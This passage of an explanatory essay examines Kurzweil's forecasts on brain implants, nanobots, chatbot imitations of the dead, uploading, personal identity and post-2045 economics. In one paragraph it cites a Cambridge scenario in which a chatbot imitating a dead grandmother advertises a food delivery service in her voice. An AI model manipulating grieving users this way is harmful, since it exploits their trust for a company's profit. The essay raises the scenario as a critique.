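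Decoders can also pick up some words that people only imagine saying. A Stanford group reported up to 74% accuracy in 2025. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports that Neuralink has turned imagined speech into audible words, using a copy of the voice a patient had before falling ill. In every case the decoder works on words the person has chosen to say or imagine, so it is far from capturing abstract thought.

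Less invasive devices generally record less. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a blood vessel, but the vessel wall separates the 16 electrodes from the neurons. According to *Toward a fully wireless endovascular neural interface*, existing devices of this type need a 50-centimetre lead to a unit in the chest. In 2026 Chinese regulators approved Neuracle's NEO, whose electrodes rest outside the brain's tough outer membrane.

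Ultrasound can power tiny implants without wires. *DustNet* (Pinkenburg, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of up to eight such implants, designed for nerves outside the brain. Each has a transducer 0.7 millimetres wide, about 90 times the width of a red blood cell. If the implants were in the brain, the skull would block at least 97% of the ultrasound's energy at the usual frequencies. Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, hopes to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue by combining ultrasound with molecules that interact with neurons.

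### From a thousand channels to 300 million

If every pattern recognizer in Kurzweil's theory needed its own channel, the link would need 300 million channels. Connecting only the top 1% would take 3 million. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) allows 48,000 bits a second for each channel in a large implant, and the data rates below use that figure.

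| | Neuralink N1 | Top 1% of recognizers | All recognizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1,024 | 3 million | 300 million |
| Raw data per second | About 200 million bits | 144 billion bits | 14.4 trillion bits |
| Power to send it at 1 picojoule a bit | 0.2 milliwatts | 144 milliwatts | 14.4 watts |
| Date if channels double every year | – | 2038 | 2044 |
| Date if they double every 7.4 years | – | 2111 | 2160 |

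The slower rate comes from Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Channel counts on recent devices have grown faster. But even if they doubled every year from now on, linking to every recognizer would not be possible until the mid-2040s, too late for the link to multiply anyone's intelligence for a decade before 2045.

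Heat is a more immediate limit. An implant should not warm the brain by more than about 1 °C, so a device of a few cubic centimetres can use about 70 milliwatts. Sen and colleagues allot about 10 milliwatts of this to communication, leaving the rest for other electronics and a safety margin. Today's implants typically use 100 to 10,000 picojoules to send each bit, and the 1 picojoule in the table is a long-term goal.

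Neuralink's implant sends out only about one million of the 200 million bits it collects each second. Software can compress neural recordings less than tenfold without losing information, so the implant has to discard some of it to reach that rate. The remaining data is enough to move a cursor, but it could lack details that a cloud neocortex would need.

A smarter code would reduce the load. Suppose each recognizer reported only when it fired, about once a second. Its report would need 29 bits to identify it among 300 million:

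300 million × 29 bits = 8.7 billion bits a second

At 1 picojoule a bit, this would take 8.7 milliwatts, just within the limit. Nanobots would also spread their heat through the whole brain, which already gives off around 20 watts. The total power is therefore less of a problem than the power available to each nanobot. One that produced 50 picowatts from blood sugar, as Hogg and Freitas thought possible, could send only one bit every two seconds at 100 picojoules a bit. Its antenna or ultrasound source would be only thousandths of a millimetre wide, so in practice it would be even slower.

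All this covers only reading signals from the brain. To write signals to it, a nanobot must stimulate one neuron, or one small group, without disturbing the neighbours, whereas an electrode usually activates many neurons at once.

The distance between the brain and the computer also adds delay. Sen and colleagues say that control of movement or speech feels natural only if the whole loop takes less than about 50 milliseconds, and ideally less than 10. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so for a 10-millisecond loop the computer would have to be within 1,000 kilometres, even if it did its calculations instantly. Slower kinds of thinking could tolerate longer delays. When Neil deGrasse Tyson asked on StarTalk what would happen in a Wi-Fi dead zone, Kurzweil said this was something "we're going to have to overcome".

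Finally, the brain and the computer would need a common code. *We Are the Borg*, a review in The American Scholar of Kurzweil's 2024 book, suggested that connecting a brain to programs that process information differently might produce "an incoherent jumble". Tyson similarly said that computing was advancing much faster than knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil replied that scientists already understood enough about the neocortex, and cited language models as an example of how much computers had captured.

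Language models learn from text, so they are poor evidence that anyone can read the brain's own code for an abstract idea. But people might not have to work out the code in advance, because the brain and the computer can both learn. In 2014, researchers in Pittsburgh changed how monkeys' brain activity moved a cursor. The monkeys adapted within hours when the new rules used their existing patterns of activity, but struggled when the rules required unfamiliar ones. Later work showed that monkeys could learn some unfamiliar patterns over several days. Using a cloud neocortex would require far more learning, because it would involve millions of new signals.

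### Electronics that travel in the blood

The experiment closest to Kurzweil's picture comes from Deblina Sarkar's laboratory at MIT. Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025) injected tiny electronic devices into the veins of mice, and some settled in the brain. The researchers call the method Circulatronics and describe it in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*.

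Each device is a disc 10 micrometres across and about 0.2 micrometres thick. It is essentially a solar cell, with light-absorbing plastic between two electrodes. The researchers chemically attached the discs to monocytes, immune cells that travel to inflamed tissue and can cross the blood–brain barrier. When near-infrared light shines through the skull, a disc produces a small voltage that can make nearby neurons fire.

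The researchers first injected a bacterial substance deep into the brains of mice to cause inflammation, which gave the cells a target. They then put about two million of the cell-and-disc hybrids into a vein. Three days later, around 14,000 discs had reached the brain. They found almost none in mice that received discs without cells, or in mice without inflammation, so the immune cells must have guided the discs there.

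The discs also worked. After 20 minutes of flashing light, the target area had about 318 recently active cells per square millimetre, compared with 108 in mice that had the hybrids but no light and 76 in mice that received light and ordinary monocytes. Activity faded to normal within a few tens of micrometres of the target's edge. In a separate test, the researchers recorded 64 neurons or small groups of neurons, and 14 responded to the light.

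The treated mice moved normally and recognised objects as well as untreated mice did. The hybrids had cleared from the major organs after ten days. Discs placed directly in the brain were still there after six months, with no sign of harm.

Getting electronics from a vein into the brain without surgery once looked like a serious obstacle to Kurzweil's forecast, and this is real progress on it. But the discs still cannot record, compute or send anything out, which is most of what he wants. All discs of one type respond to the same light, although adding a second type that responds to another colour would allow two groups to work separately. Each disc produced about half a nanowatt when lit through a mouse's brain and skull, roughly ten times what Hogg and Freitas expected a nanobot to get from blood sugar. A human head is much thicker, so less light would get through.

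The delivery method would also be difficult to scale up. Only 0.7% of the discs arrived. At that rate, getting 300 million into a human brain would take about 43 billion monocytes, at least ten times as many as a person normally has in their blood. A healthy person who wanted to be more intelligent would also have no inflammation to attract the monocytes. MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery* reports that the team hopes to use other cells that seek out particular brain regions, and to add sensing and computing to the discs. The team also hopes to begin human trials by late 2028, for diseases such as brain cancer and Alzheimer's. In autumn 2026, MIT Media Lab's *Merging brain and AI at the nanoscale* still described the evidence as coming from animals.

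The same laboratory has developed an antenna that harvests power from magnetic fields, which pass through the body more easily than light. MIT Media Lab's *Nano-Implants for Wireless Brain Interfacing* lists the antenna as smaller than half a millimetre. It is meant for injectable implants but is still far too big for a capillary.

Other researchers have recorded brain activity from inside small blood vessels. In 2023 Charles Lieber's group at Harvard guided a flexible probe into vessels less than a tenth of a millimetre wide in rats' brains and detected single neurons firing on the other side of the vessel wall. This supports Kurzweil's idea that a device could record neurons from the bloodstream, though the probe needed a wire to carry its signals out. *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* describes another electrode that travels through a blood vessel and then pierces the wall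 to touch the brain tissue. No device yet can record neurons and also travel freely like the MIT discs.

### What a link would add to a screen

Tyson asked Kurzweil why anything should be put into the brain if a smartphone gives "just as good access to the cloud". Kurzweil granted that this was "a point", but answered that nanobots would not require surgery, that typing is awkward, and that a link in the brain would be instant and always there. He had himself called phones "brain extenders" in 2013.

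A healthy person today can exchange information faster through a screen than through a brain implant. People typically type about 50 words a minute, speak 150 and read 240, while the Davis speech decoder produces about 56. Better implants could exceed those speeds, but thinking may be the slower step. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people make choices at only about 10 bits a second in tasks ranging from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. If so, a faster connection would not help much with deciding what to ask an AI or whether to believe its answer. But their estimate excludes the brain's unconscious processing, some of which Kurzweil also wants to extend.

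Kurzweil gives a stronger answer in his 2024 book. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he says the link will allow "even more abstract thought than our organic brains can currently support". Someone with a larger neocortex would understand a difficult idea directly, while someone using a screen would still have to read an AI's explanation of it.

The evidence that more neocortex would have this effect is thin. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice as many as people, but they have not developed science. Among people, brain size explains only about 6% of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to a 2015 review. How neurons are arranged and what they have learned must matter a great deal.

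"A millionfold" is also a measure of computing, since intelligence has no agreed unit. The two can grow at very different rates. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. On that curve, a million times more computing cuts the error in half:

1,000,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.5

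Halving a model's error can make it far more capable, but nobody would call it a million times as intelligent. Much of the improvement would also happen in the cloud, where people without implants could use it too.

The closest thing to a test of Kurzweil's stronger claim is a memory implant. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, while people with epilepsy memorised images. They used a computer model to identify the patterns of activity that went with successful recall. When they stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns, the patients' memory improved by about a third. The implant used patterns from each patient's own brain to make existing circuits work better, but it added no outside knowledge or concepts.

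## Mind files, imitations of the dead and personal identity

Kurzweil thinks of death as a loss of information. In 2009 he told *Rolling Stone* that a person is "a mind file", software that has no backup and is lost when its hardware fails. A mind file would hold enough information to restore someone's memories, skills and personality. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he began thinking about how to bring back the dead after his father, Fredric, died in 1970.

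Kurzweil has described three ways to copy a person, and each would save something different.

| Copy | Kurzweil's date | Made from | Would hold | Would lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicant | Late 2020s | Letters, recordings and other people's memories | What the person said, and how they seemed to others | Whatever nobody recorded or remembers |
| Cloud backup | Mid-2040s | The link between brain and cloud | The thinking that already ran on computers | Anything still held only in neurons |
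| Upload | End of the 2030s | A full brain scan | The brain's connections and chemistry | A body |

Kurzweil calls an artificial imitation of a particular person a "replicant". In a 2024 Guardian interview quoted by PC Gamer, he said that he intends to make one of himself and thinks everyone will have that option in the late 2020s. He has also said that if strangers befriended his replicant, he would be proud of it, much as parents are proud of their children, which suggests he regards it as someone other than himself.

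Kurzweil's fourth bridge is the cloud backup. Once most of a person's thinking happens on computers, that part can be copied like any other data. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) describes a scenario from his latest book in which someone is restored to a newly made body after a fatal accident. Kurzweil expects the biological part of the mind to provide only a tiny share of its computing power in the 2040s, but that part could still be important. If a woman's childhood memories were still only in her neurons, the backup would leave them out unless nanobots had recorded those neurons as well.

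In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined an upload that would have to include everything, down to the level and position of all the neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. He also wanted to give the upload a real or virtual body, because so much human thought concerns the body and because "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed".

People often use the term "mind file" for much less information than an upload would contain. In *Virtually Human*, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt describes a "mindfile" as a database of someone's posts, photographs and opinions that special software could make conscious. A million words of text takes up about 6 megabytes. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for an upload was 125 petabytes, about 20 billion times as much. Software can fill some of the gap with general information about people, but it cannot supply memories that only one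 person had.

### Fredric Kurzweil's boxes

Fredric Kurzweil was a conductor and pianist in Vienna. In 1937 an American philanthropist, Gertrude Sumner Ely, heard him perform and offered to help if he ever needed anything. The Nazis annexed Austria the next year, and Ely sponsored the visa that got him out. He lived to see his teenage son, Ray, win a science prize for a program that composed music. In Kushner's *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Ray recalls his father's pride more clearly than the prize.

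Fredric left about 50 boxes of papers. In 2016 Kurzweil began turning them into a chatbot, according to NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023). This meant digitising thousands of documents, including lecture notes, love letters and job applications. Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist who never met her grandfather, learned to read the handwriting and typed up many of the papers.

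The chatbot was essentially a search engine. Kurzweil and his colleagues had made a program that searched 200,000 books for the sentence that best answered a question. He applied the same technology to a single book containing everything his father, Fredric, had written. The program answered each question with the most relevant lines, so every answer was in Fredric's own words.

Kurzweil had not expected much, because many of his father's papers were about where a choir should sit or how to pay for it. But when he asked who the most interesting composer was, the answer was Brahms, and when he asked about the meaning of life, the answer was love. He found the conversation more interesting than talking to his father, who would have been preoccupied with practical matters. In the Guardian interview, he said it was "a little bit like talking to him".

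PC Gamer's writer went too far in taking this to mean that the imitation was not like Fredric at all. The chatbot's words were Fredric's own, and in Kurzweil and Kurzweil's *Simulation = Memory + Emotion*, a conversation between father and daughter, Kurzweil says that its side of the dialogue sounds like Fredric. But the chatbot could not say anything new, and it could quote one of his sentences in a context that changed the meaning.

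The archive was also one-sided. Amy told NPR that her grandfather was shy and fully expressed himself only through music, which the chatbot did not include. The family has not found a recording of his voice. She called the chatbot "a reflection of him" and said the technology was already out of date by 2023, when she published *Artificial*, her graphic memoir about the project. She told Publishers Weekly (2023) that she had wanted to ground her father's theories in a specific human experience. For the book, she tried playing the algorithm herself, inventing things her grandfather might have said. It bothered her that he could not correct them, as living people in her books can.

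The Georgia Review's *on Artificial* notes such chatbots are sometimes awkward and limited to surviving texts, but suggests they could still pass knowledge between generations. That seems a fair description of what this one did for Amy.

The chatbot is only a small part of a plan that Kurzweil had described by 2009. Nanobots would recover DNA from his father's grave, and others would enter the brains of people who knew Fredric and extract their memories of him. An AI would combine the DNA and memories with the boxes of papers. Kurzweil accepts that people could argue the result was not his father, but he has said that "it would be more like my father than my father would be", had he lived.

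This makes some sense if it means that a living Fredric would have kept changing for another half century, while the replicant would stay close to the man his son remembers. But then the replicant would preserve the memory of Fredric rather than Fredric himself. His DNA would reveal a lot about his body and a little about his temperament, but none of his experiences. Other people's memories would show how he behaved around them.

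Nobody could properly check whether a replicant of Kurzweil's father was accurate. Kurzweil has suggested a "Fredric Kurzweil Turing test", in which people who knew his father would judge whether the replicant seemed like him, but he concedes that their memories are imperfect. If an AI had also used those memories to build the replicant, the test would not be independent, because the judges would be comparing the replicant with one of its sources.

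### Talking to imitations of the dead

Unlike Kurzweil's chatbot, language models can answer any question in someone's style, even one that person never considered, but they make up the answers.

The journalist James Vlahos began before such models were good enough. He recorded his dying father, and the transcripts came to 91,970 words, as he describes in *A Son’s Race To Give His Dad Virtual Immortality*. He then built a "Dadbot" with software from PullString, a company that made talking characters. He later founded HereAfter AI, which interviews people while they are alive so that relatives can ask questions and hear answers in the person's own voice.

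Joshua Barbeau needed much less material to imitate his fiancée, Jessica, who had died eight years before. He gave a website called Project December a short description and some of her old messages, and the language model supplied the rest. The reporter Jason Fagone told Apple News that Barbeau wanted to say the things he wished he had said while she was alive. In Orato's *Father uses artificial intelligence (AI) to talk to his dead son* (2024), the Argentine scientist David Burchkartd describes sending a first message, "Hi, son, it's Dad. I miss you," to an imitation of his son Brian that he made on Character.ai after Brian died in a traffic accident.

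There is still little evidence about how such chatbots affect grieving people. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten people who had used chatbots after a death, some of which imitated the person who had died. The users generally found them helpful, partly because they could talk at any hour and say what they had left unsaid. But all ten had chosen to use a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group. About one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief, which stays intense for many months and disrupts daily life. The ten interviews cannot show whether an imitation would help or hinder those people's recovery.

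The companies' interests may also differ from their users'. In 2024 Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of Cambridge described a scenario in which a chatbot imitating someone's grandmother starts recommending a food delivery service in her voice. They proposed giving users a dignified way to retire an imitation. A company that charges a monthly fee loses income when a user does this, so it has a reason to make it difficult.

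### How well a model can predict one person

An imitation can have a convincing style and still be inaccurate. Researchers can test accuracy with living people by asking them and their imitations the same questions.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for a test of this kind. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then took surveys and a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the measures two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice.

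The researchers gave a language model information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict. The revised version of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
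| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details, such as age and gender | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats the study's original headline result, that simulations based on interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. This makes the simulations sound closer to copies than they are, because on the revised figures, someone who ignored the individual and always chose the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. A more informative measure is the share of the remaining gap that the personal information closed, which was half for the interview alone and two-thirds for the interview and survey together.

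With the interview and survey, the model predicted personality fairly well. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual scores, compared with 0.95 for their own retest. But the extra information did not improve its predictions of what people did in the games, where it predicted more rational behaviour than they showed. As a group, the simulated people were also more alike than real people, and their opinions matched their politics more closely. Together, interviews and surveys reduced most of these distortions by about half. If a replicant of someone's father had the same distortions, he would be a little too typical and too consistent.

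Other tests have been less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia tested "digital twins" of people who had each answered about 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. Much of the newer research aims to predict groups rather than individuals. For example, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares simulated and real attitudes to retirement.

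Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues have also run something close to Kurzweil's Turing test. They trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then alive. They asked Dennett ten questions and mixed each of his answers with four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People without that expertise did little better than chance. An imitation can therefore fool strangers long before it fools anyone who knows the person well, and a grandchild who never met the person is least able to judge.

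All these studies measured opinions, traits or style. None tested whether an imitation could recall a private event missing from its data, which a replicant could do only by luck.

### Kurzweil's puzzle

Kurzweil set a far higher standard for uploads. Roger Penrose had objected that nobody can perfectly copy a quantum state. Kurzweil answered in 2001 that a copy would be good enough if it differed from the original no more than the original itself changes in a minute.

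Even a copy that good might not be the same person, and Kurzweil explained why better than many of his critics. His argument has six steps:

1. The particles in a person's body are constantly changing, so the person is not a particular collection of particles.
2. What lasts is the pattern, like the shape of water flowing around rocks in a stream. A person therefore seems to be a pattern.
3. Suppose someone scans Kurzweil's brain while he is asleep and creates a new Ray with the same pattern. In the morning they tell him they no longer need his old brain. He would object, because he is still there, so the new Ray is not him.
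4. Now suppose that surgeons replace his neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time. After each operation he feels like the same person and his friends agree. At no point are there two Rays.
5. Yet the result is the same as if someone had made the new Ray and then destroyed the old one. If copying and destroying would end his existence, so would gradual replacement.
6. But nature already replaces his particles gradually. Is he constantly turning into someone else who happens to resemble him?

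He repeated the puzzle in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) and in *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, where he added that "Ray 2" would begin to have different experiences as soon as he existed.

The facts behind the first step are partly wrong. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil writes that the material in people's bodies is completely replaced within months. But carbon dating has shown that the DNA in most neurons of the cortex is about as old as the person, and some proteins in rats' brains last for more than a year. This does not weaken the argument much, because few people would say that their identity depends on keeping the same atoms in their DNA.

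The fifth step is more open to objection. Copying a brain and destroying the original may produce the same machine as gradual replacement, but gradual replacement keeps one brain working throughout, while copying starts a second brain and stops the first. Anyone who thinks that continuity matters can therefore accept gradual replacement and reject the copy without contradiction.

Kurzweil's best defence would be to ask how gradual the replacement of neurons has to be. Replacing all 86 billion over ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second. If the person survives that, it is hard to say why they would not survive the same replacement in a year, a day or a second. Nobody has found a speed at which the person would no longer survive, though a slower process feels safer.

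In his 2005 book, Kurzweil went through the same argument without resolving the contradiction. He concluded that "despite these dilemmas" he still considered himself a pattern that persists over time. He also applied the argument to cryonics, his own fallback plan. He wrote that if doctors revived a frozen person by rebuilding the brain from new materials, the result would effectively be someone else.

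His more recent forecasts rely mainly on gradual change. He told Science Friday that by 2045 people will be able to shift their awareness between the brain and the cloud, and that it will "feel the same". If thinking moves to computers bit by bit, nobody has to destroy the old Ray. But restoring a dead person from a backup means starting a new copy after the original has stopped, which Kurzweil said would be the end of him. The fourth bridge can therefore extend a life only if he was wrong about that, or if most of the person was still running in the cloud when the body died.

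### What has to survive

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about whether the copy is the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds a replica on Mars. In a second version, it leaves the traveller alive but with a fatal heart condition, so he can talk to his replica before he dies. The two cannot be one person, because they are in different places having different thoughts. But Parfit argued that this loss of identity does not matter much, because the replica has the psychological continuity that does matter, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character.

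On Parfit's view, the sleeping Ray would lose only the experiences he had after the scan. This is consistent but hard to believe from the sleeper's position, since he would be awake by the time someone came to switch him off. Parfit admitted he sometimes found his own conclusion hard to believe.

Parfit's view also helps to distinguish Kurzweil's three kinds of copy, because psychological connections come in degrees. An accurate upload would preserve nearly all of them, a cloud backup might preserve most, and a replicant based on letters would preserve very few, however well it spoke.

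Other philosophers think a person is a living body. Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each human being is an organism, which survives as long as its biological life continues. A scan doesn't move the organism, so an upload would be a new thing with a dead person's memories. This view gives a good answer to Kurzweil's sixth step, because a body replaces its own molecules to stay alive, whereas swapping its neurons for electronics gradually ends its life. The main objection comes from imagined brain transplants. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, most people would say she went with it, but Olson has to say she stayed behind without a brain.

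Susan Schneider objects to the idea that a person is software. In *Artificial You* (2019), she points out that a program is abstract, like an equation. Unlike a person, it has no location, and it cannot do anything until a machine runs it. Two computers can run the same program, but one person cannot be in both of them. Schneider therefore thinks that even someone who believes a person is a pattern should hold that survival requires a continuous path through space and time, which a file sent to another computer does not have. She warns that people who upload themselves may die. Her argument is stronger against uploads and backups than against slow replacement, though she has doubts about that too.

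Philosophers are divided, but more of them side with Schneider. In a 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% thought the person would survive. They were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. This suggests that some of them think a person could survive being copied into a new body but not into a computer.

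### Whether anyone is there

That objection is about consciousness, or having experiences. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's 1999 book in *The New York Review of Books*, argued that Kurzweil confused simulating a mind with making one. A computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and Searle saw no reason why a simulation of a brain should feel anything. His best-known example is a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside the room think he understands, but he is only matching symbols.

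Kurzweil replied that the man is just one component, like a computer's processor. The whole system of man and rulebook might understand Chinese even if the man does not, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. This reply shows that Searle's example does not rule out conscious machines, but not that any machine is conscious. Searle never claimed that only flesh could think. He said an artificial brain would need the same causal powers as a real one, just as an artificial heart has to pump blood.

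Searle also imagined doctors gradually replacing a patient's neurons with chips. In one possible outcome, the patient's experience would slowly fade while the body went on behaving normally. The patient might be going blind but hear their own voice say that everything looked fine. Kurzweil's fourth step relies on the patient and friends agreeing after each operation, and in Searle's case they would seem to agree.

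David Chalmers, another philosopher, has given the best argument against this. If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, a patient whose experience of bright colours was fading would still report seeing them. The patient would be completely wrong about their own experience while reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that consciousness probably survives the change. His argument doesn't show that fading is impossible, and no experiment has tested his conclusion.

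Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that there "exists no objective test" that can conclusively detect consciousness, because science can only measure things that go along with it, such as behaviour or the activity of neurons. Even a machine with the same feedback loops as a brain would leave room for doubt. He expects people to accept machines as conscious anyway, because the machines will make them laugh and cry and will get angry at anyone who denies that they are conscious. He called this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument.

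Doctors have useful tests for consciousness in people. One stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and uses electrodes to measure how complicated the response is. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold that correctly classified all 150 people in their comparison group, who could say whether they had been conscious. It then identified as conscious 36 of 38 brain-damaged patients who showed minimal signs of awareness. But the test relies on people's reports to connect the measurement with experience. With a computer, the open question is whether to believe its reports, so Kurzweil's point still stands.

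In his 2024 book he goes further and adopts Chalmers's term "panprotopsychism". According to the Cato Institute, Kurzweil uses it to mean that consciousness is a fundamental force of the universe, which other physical forces cannot fully explain. This view leaves open whether an upload would be conscious. If the ingredients of experience are in matter itself, consciousness could depend on the kind of matter that runs a mind, but Kurzweil's position requires that it does not.

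Kurzweil's view of consciousness implies that no one can confirm that uploading works. In the 2001 essay, the new Ray wakes up in the machine, remembers walking into the scanner and says, "Hey, this technology really works." He would say this whether Kurzweil had survived, he was a different person with Kurzweil's memories, or he felt nothing at all.

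## Society and the universe after 2045

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that people whose minds run as software would "live out on the web" and choose a body whenever they needed one. That body might be virtual, a hologram or a swarm of nanobots in human shape. Most experience would take place in virtual settings that nanobots create inside the brain. People would still have to maintain their mind files, because storage formats go out of date, and he gave the example of a reel of magnetic tape from a 1970 computer.

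In the extract from his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that dying might become difficult, because someone with many backups of themselves may find it nearly impossible to destroy them all. If deletion were easy, a criminal could trick or force people into erasing themselves. He is optimistic about finding safeguards, and compares them to those that have protected nuclear weapons for decades.

### Work and the price of everything

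In the talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil argues that the value of most products will come to lie in the information they contain, as happened with music when it moved from records to data files. The price of information technology falls by about half each year, and he expects this to "drive down the cost of everything". Assemblers would later turn cheap raw materials into almost any product.

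According to Nautilus (2024), Kurzweil predicts in his latest book that 3-D printing will end housing shortages by the late 2020s and that vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked layers, will make food much cheaper. If house prices halved every year, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after ten years, but buyers also pay for land, permits and builders. In Texas, two companies have printed the walls of 100 houses, which went on sale for roughly $450,000 to $600,000. Several of the best-known American vertical farming companies went bankrupt or closed between 2023 and 2025. They had mostly grown salad leaves, using electric light, which costs more than sunlight.

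Kurzweil expects solar power to dominate within a decade. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and its output has been doubling about every three years. At that pace it would pass half of today's electricity use around 2033, although most of the world's energy use is not electric.

In 2001 Kurzweil compared automation to a rising ladder, with jobs removed at the bottom and better-paid ones added at the top. At the TED conference in 2018 he predicted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in rich countries by the early 2030s and worldwide by the end of that decade. He said people would live very well on it and worry mainly about meaning and purpose. But $30,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $8 trillion, more than the federal government now spends in total. Paying for it would therefore require either very fast growth or the collapse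 in prices that he expects.

Economic growth has not followed Kurzweil's forecast. In a 2001 essay, he predicted that the economy's growth rate would double about every decade. From about 4% a year in the late 1990s, it would have reached 16% by 2020. The American economy has grown by around 2% a year since 2001. He argued that official figures miss at least a percentage point a year of improvements in quality, but adding one point gives only 3%.

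### People who stay as they are

Kurzweil expects few people to refuse enhancement. He told Science Friday that those who say they would never link their brains to the cloud are like people twenty years earlier who did not expect to carry a phone. Vastly more intelligent minds would look after anyone who did refuse.

Nonbiological intelligences would certainly have the capacity to help humans. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the thinking power of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, and predicted that by 2099 nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful, at about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. A trillionth of that would still be a trillion times all biological thought. It is less certain that these intelligences would want to help, since Kurzweil relies on their reverence for the species they came from.

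The roboticist Hans Moravec expected a harsher outcome. He argued that in a completely free market, robot-run industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He compared this to what happened when a land bridge joined the Americas and northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Governments could keep people from being priced out for a long time by taxing the robots. Kurzweil's basic income depends on the same political choice, and people whose work nobody needs would have lost one of their main ways of influencing it.

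### Phones and medicines

Kurzweil responds to worries about inequality by comparing life-extending treatments to mobile phones. Thirty years ago, mobile phones worked badly and only rich people had them, but billions of people now own much better ones. He expects the treatments to become cheap in the same way, because information technologies keep offering more for the same price. The prices of recent treatments only partly support this prediction.

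| Treatment | Early price | Later price | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs, one year | Over $10,000 in 2000 | Under $45 in poorer countries in 2023 | Competition from generic copies, bulk buying |
| Sofosbuvir for hepatitis C, one course | $84,000 in the US in 2013 | Under $100 in some poorer countries | Generic copies |
| Repatha, one year | About $14,000 in the US in 2015 | $5,850 in 2018 | Resistance from insurers, a rival drug |
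| Humalog insulin, one vial | $21 in the US in 1996 | $275 in 2017, $66 in 2023 | Weak competition, then political pressure |
| Most expensive one-time gene therapy | $2.1 million in 2019 | $4.25 million in 2024 | New treatments for very rare diseases |

Pills come closest to getting cheaper the way phones have, because copying a molecule is cheap once someone has paid to discover and test it. Even then, the price usually falls because a patent ends or a government intervenes, rather than declining steadily each year. Treatments that need a hospital or a patient's own cells have been harder to make cheap. American hospital prices more than tripled between 2000 and 2022, while overall consumer prices rose by about 75%. Kurzweil's argument would suit mass-produced nanobots better than it suits the biotechnology that must keep people alive until nanobots arrive.

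Delay also matters more with medicine than with phones, because people who need a life-extending drug may die before they can get it. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, but millions of people in Africa died before the drugs became widely available there. Cheap technology does not make lifespans equal either. Nearly every American adult has a mobile phone, yet Raj Chetty's team found that the richest 1% of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%.

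### Turning matter into computers

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges matter into what futurists call computronium, material organised to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Swarms of nanobots would travel to other planetary systems and use carbon and other elements there to build computers and more nanobots.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil took the upper limit on computing from the physicist Seth Lloyd. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly anything can change from one distinct state to another, and the maximum rate depends on its energy:

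operations per second ≤ 4E / h

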